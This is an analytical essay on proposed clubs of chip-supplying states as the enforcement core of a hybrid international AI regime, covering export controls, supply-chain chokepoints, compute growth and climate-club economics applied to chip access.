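# Clubs of chip-supplying states as the core of a hybrid AI regime

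## What a chip-supplier club is, and what a hybrid regime adds

A chip-supplier club is a proposed agreement among the few states that control the production of advanced AI chips. Its members would sell those chips, or the machines that make them, only to states that accept common rules on AI. In some versions, the club is the core of a hybrid regime, in which it enforces a short list of binding duties while United Nations bodies, technical standards groups and national governments deal with everything else.

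A government that wants a large data centre on its soil needs processors from a supply chain that runs through half a dozen countries or so. Today the buyer needs money, a place in the queue and perhaps a US export licence. Under a supplier club, it would also need a law, for instance one that requires any company training a very large model to give notice beforehand, test the model for dangerous capabilities and guard it against theft. Outside inspectors would check that the law exists and is enforced, and supplier states would ship chips only if the inspectors were satisfied. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes almost this arrangement, which has not yet been implemented. A new international agency would certify each state's rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and states without the certificate could not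 import advanced chips.

### Why chips, and how a state withholds them

Compute is the processing capacity available to train and run AI models. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. According to Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, some 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. Another jump of that size, which he thought possible by 2030, would take five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. Advanced AI chips are the data-centre processors built for this work, and a state without them cannot train or run the most capable models at scale. Most states have few of these chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of world AI compute at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5, leaving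 roughly 5 percent for all other countries.

Chips appeal to would-be regulators because they are physical objects with few makers. Belfield compares them with the goods on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinate their nuclear exports. Each dual-use item on that list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips. A handful of governments could plausibly track the output of these plants.

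They could not keep track of what the chips produce. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026), a commentary sceptical of chip controls, points out that developers publish their models' weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) for anyone to download, and that rivals train cheaper models on a better model's answers, a practice called distillation. Belfield concedes that his case weakens if algorithms become much more efficient or if developers learn to spread one training run over many sites. The leverage is therefore over who can build and run AI at scale, and nobody can say with much confidence how long it will last.

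The legal instrument is the export control, a law requiring government permission to send listed goods or technology abroad. On 7 October 2022 the United States applied this long-standing tool to AI hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out rules restricting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips and to build and maintain supercomputers. Sales to chip plants in China needed a licence if the plant made chips at or beyond set technical levels, such as logic chips of the 14 or 16 nanometre generation with non-planar transistors. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a "presumption of denial", while the bureau would decide those for plants owned by multinationals case by case. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to help such plants.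 The bureau cited China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human-rights abuses.

American law also reaches chips that never touch American soil. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, in the version of November 2024, an advanced chip made abroad falls under US export law if it meets two tests:

- **Origin.** The chip is the direct product of listed American technology or software, or it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself the product of such technology.
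- **Destination.** The seller knows that the chip is going to a country on one of three American lists of concern (minus certain partners), or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or parent is in Macau or in a country on one of those lists, which includes China.

A Taiwanese plant that uses one essential machine of American design must now check whether US rules require a licence before it sells AI chips to the Singapore office of a Chinese firm. Not every such sale needs one.

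This reach lets one supplier state block chips that other supplier states make, without their agreement. A club would replace this with joint decisions. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. It suggests that those allies may come to want formal procedures of this kind to restrain more powerful members inclined to act alone.

### Clubs, small groups and overlapping institutions

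Economists call a benefit a club good when members can share it without using it up and can exclude outsiders, as with a gated swimming pool. Standing permission to buy chips fits this definition better than the chips themselves do. Extending that permission to a fortieth state leaves the other thirty-nine little worse off, except in a shortage, whereas a chip sold to one buyer is no longer available to another.

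The safety that the club is meant to produce is a different sort of good, because the club can't restrict it to members. If members' rules stop somebody from using an AI model to design a pathogen, people in non-member states are safer too, even if their governments did nothing. On its own, this gives every state a reason to leave the work to others. The club tries to counter that by tying safety to something it can withhold.

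*Minilateral* means involving the smallest group of states able to solve a problem. *New Multilateralism* (2021) credits the political economist Miles Kahler with coining the word in 1992. In *Minilateralism* (2009), the journalist Moisés Naím urged governments to stop seeking agreement among nearly 200 countries and to gather only those whose actions would make the largest difference. He put the number at about 20 for climate change, because the top 20 polluters produced 75 percent of emissions, and at 21 for nuclear proliferation. Other countries could join later if they accepted the rules.

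For AI, the number of states needed depends on whether one counts compute or chokepoints in chip-making, the steps that so few firms or states control that they can deny them to others. The United States and China together hold about 90 percent of compute. A group based on chokepoints would add the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan and leave out China. Naím's formula does not determine which measure is right. A group that controls the supply can enforce a rule on buyers, but it may not include all the states most able to cause the harm.

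A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions on one subject with no single body above them. The term comes from Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). AI already has one. Its parts include the UN, UNESCO, the G7, BRICS, the Council of Europe, the technical standards bodies, the national AI safety institutes and the international AI summits, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals.

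### Three arrangements that look alike

States form groups around chips for different purposes, and public debate tends to conflate them. One way to tell the groups apart is to ask which states are outside, why, and whether they could join by changing their behaviour.

| | Denial coalition | Supply-security pact | Conditional club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stays outside | A named rival and its firms | States that have not signed up as partners | Any state without the required AI rules |
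| On what ground | The threat that suppliers see in that state | Lack of trust, or little to offer the supply chain | Missing rules, or rules that nobody enforces |
| Does compliance end the exclusion? | No | There is no set rule to comply with | Yes, and a later breach brings it back |

The October 2022 controls are a denial measure, and they become coalition policy when other supplier states adopt matching ones. They are based on what China might do militarily with the chips, so they would stay even if China passed the strictest AI safety law in the world. The package did include a conditional element for individual companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of foreign firms whose good faith it has not been able to verify, and on the day it issued the controls it added 31 firms and removed 9 that had met its requirements. Firms could therefore get off the list by complying,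 but the Chinese state had no similar way to get the controls lifted.

Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, began in December 2025 as a supply-security pact. The State Department said it was "not about isolating others", according to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies central to global AI*. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* finds that its declaration does not appear to bind signatories as a treaty would. Caixin Global argues that Washington is nonetheless turning it into a loyalty test. If so, the pact is moving towards denial, because a loyalty test depends on whose side a state takes, not on how it regulates AI.

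Chips for Peace proposes a club whose members would regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep chips from non-members. Most states willing to accept these terms could join, but a member that broke them would risk expulsion and losing its chip supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a much more restrictive aim, would also allow parties to sell chips and chip-making equipment only to one another. An earlier version of that treaty article, *AI Chip Production Monitoring* from If Anyone Builds It, presents the freedom to make and own chips under monitoring as a benefit of joining.

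Conditional access to chips does not by itself make a club of this kind. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that American export policy already works through conditional access, and cites the deal under which Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. The payment ended China's exclusion from buying those chips, but the deal set no requirements for China's AI rules.

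O'Keefe's own proposal is also ambiguous, because he leaves open whether membership should be for democracies only. If so, an autocracy that met every safety standard would still get no chips, and for that state the club would be a denial coalition. The same doubt arises over any supplier state with a rival. Its promise to sell to all who comply has value only if it would sell to the rival too, and a government that has spent years under export controls has reason to question whether it would.

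### Why join a small core to wider bodies

Bodies that include nearly every state seldom bind their members. UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is the standard example. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it the first universal instrument on the subject, and all 193 member states adopted it, despite strong opposition during the talks from Russia, Iran and others. It is a recommendation, so a state that ignores it breaks no treaty. Naím saw the same weakness in trade, climate and arms control. He overgeneralizes somewhat, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, which 185 countries agreed to extend in 1995, is both broad and binding. Broad membership makes binding duties slow and rare, but not impossible.

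*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, notes that small clubs such as the G7 and the OECD can often set policy faster than larger bodies because their members already agree on a good deal. But those policies may not be binding. The code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 issued in 2023, for example, is voluntary. A small group can take on duties more easily, but it still needs a way to enforce them, and the chip proposals would use the supply of chips.

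A small group of states cannot consent on behalf of those it leaves out. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, cites a UN advisory body's count of 118 countries that belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives, most of them in the Global South. Naím expected excluded states to call minilateral deals undemocratic but thought the deals worth making anyway. Opinio Juris' *Debating "Minilateralism"* (2009) replied that he and his fellow debaters had almost entirely ignored questions of law and norms. The complaint matters in practice for a chip club, because an importing state that regards the rules as somebody else's may comply only on paper or look for another seller.

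A hybrid regime therefore tries to combine the two. Stauffacher bases his proposal on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left other banking rules national. Binding duties would cover only loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply only to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond earlier ones. Technical cooperation, such as common testing methods and formats for reporting incidents, would be voluntary. Each state would keep control of its content rules, data policy and industrial strategy.

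His core covers a narrow subject, but he wants all states to negotiate it through the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the same obligations for American, Chinese and European developers. The chip-club approach also limits the core's membership, because only a few states have chips to withhold. In the kind of hybrid regime discussed here, the core must have both few duties and few states enforcing them.

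Because the core controls the supply of chips, its job is to decide which states may buy them, track where they go, and cut off or restore access. Belfield's version, the Secure Chips Agreement, would first give each top-end chip a unique identity and a registry entry, then introduce custody records and random audits, and later add security features on the chip itself.

Rules for companies stay in national law. In Belfield's scheme each government, not the club, requires notice of large training runs, checks security, audits data centres and may eventually decide whether a risky model can be released. O'Keefe proposes a similar division for political reasons, arguing that states guard their sovereignty over their AI industries too closely to accept a world regulator. A central organisation would instead write the standards, and members would put them into their own law. The club would not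 deal at all with models that lack dangerous capabilities.

In a hybrid regime, universal bodies do the work that depends on wide trust. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides global AI governance into four functions: scientific understanding, norms and standards, sharing of benefits, and collective security. It argues that some tasks call for UN-style membership, while others may be feasible only in narrow coalitions. Stauffacher proposes that the UN's new scientific panel review the compute threshold at fixed intervals, because any fixed number becomes a weaker guide to capability as algorithms grow more efficient.

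Access to AI is one of two functions that do not divide as neatly between a UN forum and the supplier club. Stauffacher argues that most states will reject binding rules on extreme risks unless the same bargain brings them AI they can use, and he warns that many in the Global South think the comparable promise of peaceful nuclear technology was not fully kept. A UN forum can negotiate a promise of access, but the supplier states have to deliver it where it involves advanced chips.

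The other is certification, the formal finding that a state's rules and their enforcement meet the standard. Belfield would have an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, certify states, promote research and share benefits. O'Keefe relies on expert inspection, peer review among members and the intelligence services of the strongest states. Suppliers that do the certifying must judge their own customers and sometimes their competitors, but if they leave it to a universal body, they must be ready to ship chips based on a decision they do not control.

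Some scholars would prefer no core at all. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that consolidating AI governance is premature and that today's scattered efforts better suit a technology that changes this fast. That objection applies mainly to a single world regulator, since a hybrid regime leaves most existing bodies where they are. The Carnegie Endowment paper raises a problem that is harder to avoid. Where no institution stands above the rest, dissatisfied states can seek a friendlier forum or found a rival one. A core that withholds chips would give them a stronger motive to do so.

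## Which states control the supply of advanced AI chips

A core of supplier states can attach conditions to chips only if buyers cannot get the chips elsewhere. No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Each step of production has its own leading firms, and the governments with power over those firms vary by step. The table covers the steps from circuit design to finished server for a processor such as Nvidia's Rubin.

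| Step | Main firms | States with legal power | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Nvidia chips make up most of the world's AI compute |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States, Germany | Three main firms |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML, with optics from Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany | ASML is the only maker |
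| Other equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | A few makers for each type of tool |
| Materials | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo | Japan | A few makers for each material |
| Logic fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | 50%, 33% and 18% |
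| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States | TSMC leads |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Super Micro | Taiwan, United States, states that host the plants | Many makers |

The percentages are shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. For the other steps, the table relies on how few firms do the work, which is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how quickly another firm could enter.

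### From design to server

Nvidia's engineers in California design the processor with specialised software, most of it American. The research institute Epoch AI tracks five major vendors of AI chips in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and only one of them, Huawei, is not American. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute, but American control of chip design does not depend on Nvidia. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU processors, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

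A chip plant then prints the design onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML can build. In *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview, O'Keefe said that the order backlog ran to several years. He also said that Japanese firms had been good at making the older machines and had helped develop EUV, but had tried and failed to build EUV machines of their own. ASML depends on Zeiss in Germany for the mirrors. An ASML subsidiary makes the light source in San Diego, which gives the US government leverage over a Dutch product.

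Between rounds of printing, other machines deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material. American and Japanese companies make most of these machines. Japanese companies are also especially strong suppliers of silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals that coat them.

TSMC, in Taiwan, does most of the fabrication. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives its share of all contract chip-making, which includes cheap, older chips, so the figure understates TSMC's position in AI. For advanced chips alone, O'Keefe put the share at 90 percent in 2024, with Samsung and Intel as the only major competitors. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were running at full capacity.

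The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit close beside it and supply it with data. South Korea's two producers had about 83 percent of HBM revenue, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a common base, and TSMC does much of this work too. Finally, companies such as Foxconn and Super Micro build the package into servers, but they have plants in many countries, so this step is not a chokepoint.

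### Whose refusal is enough

An advanced chip has to pass through every production step, so blocking any one step stops supply. But firms at the same step can replace each other, so a refusal works only if it includes every state with a capable firm at that step. The smallest group of states that can stop supply is therefore the smallest group that is home to all the capable firms at one step.

Leaving aside China's own chips, whose output is still small, a single state could stop the supply of advanced AI chips. The United States could do so through chip design, and the Netherlands through EUV lithography. Stopping the supply of memory would take both South Korea and the United States, and stopping leading-edge fabrication would take those two and Taiwan. In practice, several governments could do great damage alone, though they differ in how fast they could do it and whether they could choose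 who is harmed.

**The United States** can act quickly and target a particular buyer. Withholding American designs would not be enough, because a foreign company could design its own chip and order it from TSMC. The foreign direct product rule can reach such chips, but only when the buyer has ties to certain countries. Washington would have to extend the rule to set conditions for every importing state. It came close in January 2025 with a framework that capped exports of compute to most countries, but has since rescinded that framework (CNAS, *Global Compute and National Security*, 2025). Feith, a former US official who wants tighter controls, warns in his Senate testimony *AI and the American Dream* (2026) that the current rules may be drafted in a way that lets Chinese firms order advanced chips from TSMC and Samsung.

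If **Taiwan** cut off its supply of advanced chips, Samsung and Intel would still make some. But TSMC's rivals could not replace its output for years if it still makes around 90 percent of all advanced chips. **South Korea** is in a similar position with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If it cut off supply, Micron would still make HBM, but it has less than a fifth of the market, and processors without HBM are of little use for large AI systems.

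A refusal by **the Netherlands** to export chip-making machines would not reduce the supply of chips at first, because chip-makers already own the machines they are using. It would prevent them from adding capacity and, if it extended to spare parts and repairs, gradually reduce the capacity they have. It would also be hard to target at one importing state. The Dutch government can forbid ASML to ship a machine to a particular plant, but it can't decide who buys that plant's chips, because European export law has no equivalent of the American rule. It would have to threaten the chip-makers themselves.

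**Japan** is the hardest to judge. Chip plants use up wafers and chemicals continuously, so a Japanese embargo could hurt chipmakers within months, once stocks ran out. The damage would depend on whether firms elsewhere could match the quality of Japanese materials, which probably varies by material.

One state can therefore stop the supply of advanced chips, but it cannot alone keep a buyer from making its own. Chip-making requires many machines besides EUV, and American, Japanese and Dutch firms compete to sell much of this equipment. Feith complains that China still buys enormous volumes of equipment from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, at the expense of American firms that face tighter rules. Denying a buyer these machines for long would require all three governments to take part, or an American rule strong enough to bind the other two.

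Joint control of advanced AI chips requires the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, and joint control of the chipmaking machines requires the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Chung, in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, names the same five states and says that they control virtually every critical point in the supply chain. Germany is arguably a sixth, because ASML cannot build an EUV machine without the German company Zeiss.

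### Withholding chips and withholding machines

Withholding chips works quickly because a buyer that fails to meet the club's conditions misses its next delivery, and its planned data centres stay empty. The club can also reward compliance by quickly restoring supply. It cannot take back chips it has already sold, but it keeps its leverage over the buyer because those chips soon fall behind newer ones.

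A new chip plant takes years to build and bring up to full output, so a country denied chipmaking machines today loses chips it would have made several years from now. Once a country has the machines, it can use them for many years, whatever it does about AI safety. The club would then have leverage only through parts, software and servicing.

The long denial of EUV machines to China is the best available test of how much such controls can achieve. Feith argues that American coordination with the Netherlands since 2019 has kept China from making advanced chips at scale. He cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, roughly 1 to 2 percent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. Lithography can't account for the whole gap, since the United States also restricted other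 equipment, but the gap is far too large to dismiss as evidence.

China has nonetheless done better with older machines than many observers expected. O'Keefe acknowledged in 2024 that China was making 7-nanometre chips at some scale without EUV. According to Chung, current controls still allow older deep ultraviolet machines into China on condition that their owners do not use them for advanced production, and some industry experts say these machines can make Huawei's AI chips. A ban on EUV machines therefore achieves less if China can still buy deep ultraviolet ones.

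Most importing states have no plant that could use an EUV machine, so a club could not influence them by threatening to withhold one. It has to put conditions on chips instead. Control of the machines still matters because it stops a new supplier from emerging and selling chips without conditions.

### What happens to a frozen stock

A club of chip-supplying states controls the new chips a country receives each year, but not the compute it already has. The club's threat to withhold chips works because the leading AI systems are growing so fast that, without new deliveries, a country's existing compute is soon small by comparison.

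Suppose a country's computing cluster is as large as the world's leading one on the day its chip supply stops, and leading systems grow by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the country's cluster will be 1/*g*ᵗ of the leader's size. Epoch AI found a *g* of 2.5 in a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the cluster falls to 40 percent of the leader's size after one year, 16 percent after two and 6.4 percent after three, even though it performs as many calculations as before.

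Newer data from Epoch AI allow a check on the growth rate, although each series measures something slightly different.

| What is growing | Growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| World AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6 times | 38% | 15% | 5.7% |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 3% |
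| World capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6 times | 22% | 5% | 1% |

The original rate still fits the world's total supply well, but it now looks too low for the largest sites. Epoch AI calculates that the record size for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. In September 2024, the record-holder was Colossus 1, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. By late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus had about 760,000. A country that had matched Colossus 1 and then received no more chips would have fallen to 13 percent of the leader's size in 21 months. Still, two years of very rapid building are limited evidence that the same rate will continue for a third.

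The last row, on how much work AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) can do on the world's chips, needs more caution. Its faster growth suggests that older chips fall behind even more quickly at this work than a count of calculations would imply. But if some of the improvement comes from software that also runs on older chips, a country whose stock of chips is frozen would benefit too.

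Most importantly, the example omits progress in algorithms. According to CNAS, which relies on research from 2024, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every eight months. If that pace continued for three years and the frozen cluster's owners learned the new methods, they could train a model that would have needed about 23 times as much compute at the start. The leader would benefit from the same methods, so the country would still be far behind. But a club concerned with safety also has to consider absolute capability. If some level of capability is enough to help somebody build a biological weapon, a country with a frozen stock may reach it a few years after the leader.

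The country's stock of chips may not be frozen. Chips fail and need replacing, which makes its position worse, but it can also rent compute abroad, smuggle chips in or make its own. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, which runs on the company's own chips, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

The assumption that an importing state starts out equal to the leader is also unrealistic in nearly every case. A country with a few thousand chips would not train the world's best model in any case. It would suffer because its hospitals, companies and ministries would want more AI than its data centres could run and would have to buy the service from abroad.

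The threat of losing access to chips also has no force against the largest owners of compute, which are based in the United States, itself a supplier state. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Unless the other suppliers were willing to cut off the United States, only American law could make those companies follow the club's rules.

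### Whether the concentration will last

Chip fabrication has become more concentrated. TSMC's share of contract chip-making revenue rose from 70.2 to 72.5 percent in the year to mid-2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026), a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group. China's three largest contract chip-makers together had about 8.5 percent, down from a peak of about 9.7 percent in 2022, even though they had built a lot of capacity for older kinds of chips. The share held by Samsung, the main alternative to TSMC, fell from 12.4 percent in early 2023 to 5.9 percent, according to the same outlet's *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026). Because these are shares of revenue, they partly reflect TSMC's high prices and are a poor guide to what China could make if cost were no object.

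South Korea leads the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though the top firm may have changed. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, SK hynix's share of HBM revenue fell from 58 to 50 percent while Samsung's rose from 21 to 33, lifting South Korea's combined share from 79 to about 83 percent. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein, based on Korean export data, that Samsung moved ahead in the third quarter. The most likely challenger from outside South Korea is China's CXMT, which in the third quarter had 9 percent of the market for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is built. Analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) expect that share to shrink as Korean firms ship more of the newest HBM.

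New plants could shift control of supply more than these market shares suggest. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona. Its first plant in Japan makes older generations, and it planned its German plant for them too. Rapidus, a Japanese company with heavy state support, is trying to produce leading-edge chips in Hokkaido.

The Arizona plants weaken Taiwan's veto. If Taiwan refused to supply a buyer, the United States could in principle keep those plants producing, though they would still depend on TSMC's engineers and know-how. Taiwan also keeps control over any chips that go back there for packaging. If Rapidus succeeded, Japan would make advanced chips as well as supply machines and materials. A joint refusal at the fabrication step would then need four states instead of three. The German plant changes little for AI.

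None of this would give importing states a seller outside the club if the United States, Japan and Taiwan were all members. It would shift bargaining power among the members, mostly towards the United States. The Netherlands' position would stay much the same, because every new leading-edge plant needs ASML's machines.

The greater danger to the club is a supply chain that does not depend on any of its members. CNAS warns that heavy use of export controls may encourage one. It points to a Chinese state fund of close to $100 billion for chip-making, and to calls from close American allies for non-American compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that supply-chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer governments delay an agreement. The figures for fabrication and memory show no loosening yet, but it would take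 time to appear in them, because a rival chain would probably serve its home market for years before exporting many chips.

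## Why a state would join: climate-club theory applied to chips

A few states can withhold advanced AI chips, but an importing state still has to decide whether the chips are worth the rules that come with them. Economists have studied a similar choice in climate policy, where each country decides whether to pay for emission cuts that benefit everyone, and their answer partly applies to chips.

### Why voluntary treaties stay small or shallow

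A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost of those cuts but shares the benefit with the rest of the world. It is therefore better off letting other countries cut while it doesn't, which economists call free-riding. AI safety rules can create the same incentive, because they also protect people in states that don't adopt them.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out how large the shortfall would be. In his model, a country's welfare is its output, minus what it spends on abatement (cutting emissions), minus the damage it suffers from the whole world's emissions. A government that looks only to its own country's welfare then sets this carbon price:

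*own price = country's share of world output × global social cost of carbon*

The social cost of carbon is the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does. If the worldwide damage is $25, a country with a tenth of world output will choose a carbon price of $2.50, because other countries suffer the remaining $22.50. Nordhaus estimates that the average price across all countries would be about 12 percent of the price that is best for the world.

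A treaty could close this gap if countries stayed in it. The economist Scott Barrett, whose work Nordhaus draws on, asked which treaties would last without an outside authority to enforce them. He called a treaty self-enforcing if its terms suit the members as a group and no single member would do better by leaving.

A small example shows how hard this test is to pass. Suppose each unit of abatement gives every country a benefit of 2, and abating *x* units costs a country *x*². A country acting alone abates 1 unit. In a group of *n* countries that maximise their joint gain, each abates *n* units. If one leaves, it goes back to 1 unit and the others cut back to *n* − 1 each.

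| Countries in the group | Gain to each if all stay | Gain to one that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 |
| 10 | 100 | 163 |

A group of two countries is stable, and members of a group of three gain nothing by leaving. In a group of four, a country gains by leaving because the other three keep cutting emissions while it cuts only 1 unit. The gain from leaving grows with the size of the group, since each member of a larger group has to cut more. Nordhaus also finds that only groups of two or three are stable when countries are identical, and calls this the small coalition paradox. If ten such countries formed five pairs, the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient price.

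A treaty can keep more members by requiring less of them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions cuts for rich countries and had no penalty for staying out. As first designed, it would have covered 63 percent of world emissions, but by 2012 it covered barely a fifth, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. When Nordhaus started his model from Kyoto's original members, with no penalties, the coalition collapsed in every run. Nearly every state takes part in the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each chooses its own contribution and faces no sanction for missing it, as *The Club Approach* (Hovi, Sprinz and colleagues, 2017) points out.

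Barrett also reviewed existing treaties on global public goods and, according to Nordhaus, found very few that got countries to invest much more than they would have anyway. The ones that succeeded had external penalties, which affect some other part of the countries' relationship, such as trade.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Hovi and colleagues define a climate club broadly, as a group of countries that starts with fewer members than the UN climate convention and aims to cooperate on cutting emissions. They distinguish voluntary clubs from Buchanan clubs, named after the economist James Buchanan. A Buchanan club exists to produce something that only its members receive, so nobody can free-ride. Voluntary clubs exist to produce a public good and need a separate inducement to make countries join and contribute. Climate clubs are voluntary clubs, and so is a chip-supplier club, where safety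 is the public good and chips are the inducement.

Nordhaus's own club is more demanding. Each member commits to a minimum carbon price at home, through a tax or tradable permits, and charges the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, but Nordhaus finds that such duties do little to make countries join. American coal plants, for example, emit a great deal, but the United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, so a duty on that electricity would hardly matter. A tariff on all goods is a cruder tool, meant instead to make staying out expensive.

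He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions: the United States, the European Union, China, India, Russia, Japan, Canada, South Africa, Brazil, the Middle East and North Africa, Eurasia, Latin America, tropical Africa, middle-income Asia and the rest of the world. The model covers a single period and uses 2011 data. Each region compares the cost of the club's carbon price with the cost of the tariff and picks whichever leaves it better off.

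Nordhaus's test of stability is stricter than Barrett's. A club passes only if no region, and no group of regions acting together, could do better by joining or leaving. Fifteen regions can form 32,768 clubs, so Nordhaus used a search procedure instead of comparing them all. The program starts with one club, picks a random set of regions and switches each one's membership status. If the regions that switched are better off, the program keeps the new club and repeats the process. It stops when no switch improves on the current club or when the same clubs keep recurring.

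In one of his examples, all high-income countries except the United States are in a club with a carbon price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join. With no tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion by joining, because it could then tax imports from the remaining non-members. The tariff therefore adds $52.3 billion to the case for joining, making the net benefit $44.1 billion.

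Nordhaus tested four carbon prices, each with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10 percent in steps of one percentage point. Of the 44 combinations, 38 produced a stable outcome, either a club or, with no tariff, no club. The table shows some of the results.

| Carbon price per ton | Tariff on non-members | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 0% | None |
| $12.50 | 2% or more | 15 |
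| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $25 | 2% or more | 15 |
| $50 | 2% | About 3, with no stable club |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | 9% | About 4, with no stable club |
| $100 | 10% | Fewer than 15 |

In Nordhaus's model, a modest tariff brings every region into the club when the target carbon price is $25, but even the highest tariff fails to do so at $100. Nordhaus explains this by comparing the added cost of abatement with the cost of the tariff a region avoids by joining. To join at the lower target, a large country that would choose a carbon price of $2.50 on its own has to raise it to $25. At the higher target, it has to go from $10 to $100, and abatement costs rise steeply with the price. The tariff costs it the same in both cases. At medium tariffs, so many regions prefer to pay the tariff that the $100 target produces a lower average carbon price than the $50 target.

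Regions also differ in how often they join. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, Canada joined in 88 percent, the European Union in 83, the United States in 70, China in 63, India in 53 and South Africa in 45. Countries tend to join if they trade a lot, suffer much from climate change and can cut emissions cheaply.

These results depend on the generous assumptions that non-members do not retaliate and that governments have already changed trade law to permit the tariff. Nordhaus presents the model as an extended example, not a treaty proposal, and warns at length about the danger to open trade. He also rules out payments between members because, he argues, they invite betrayal. If three countries split a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and any new split can be undone in the same way. But in the model in *Climate Clubs, Participation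 and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025), a club without payments has at most three members, while voluntary payments from members to non-members let it grow to half of all countries.

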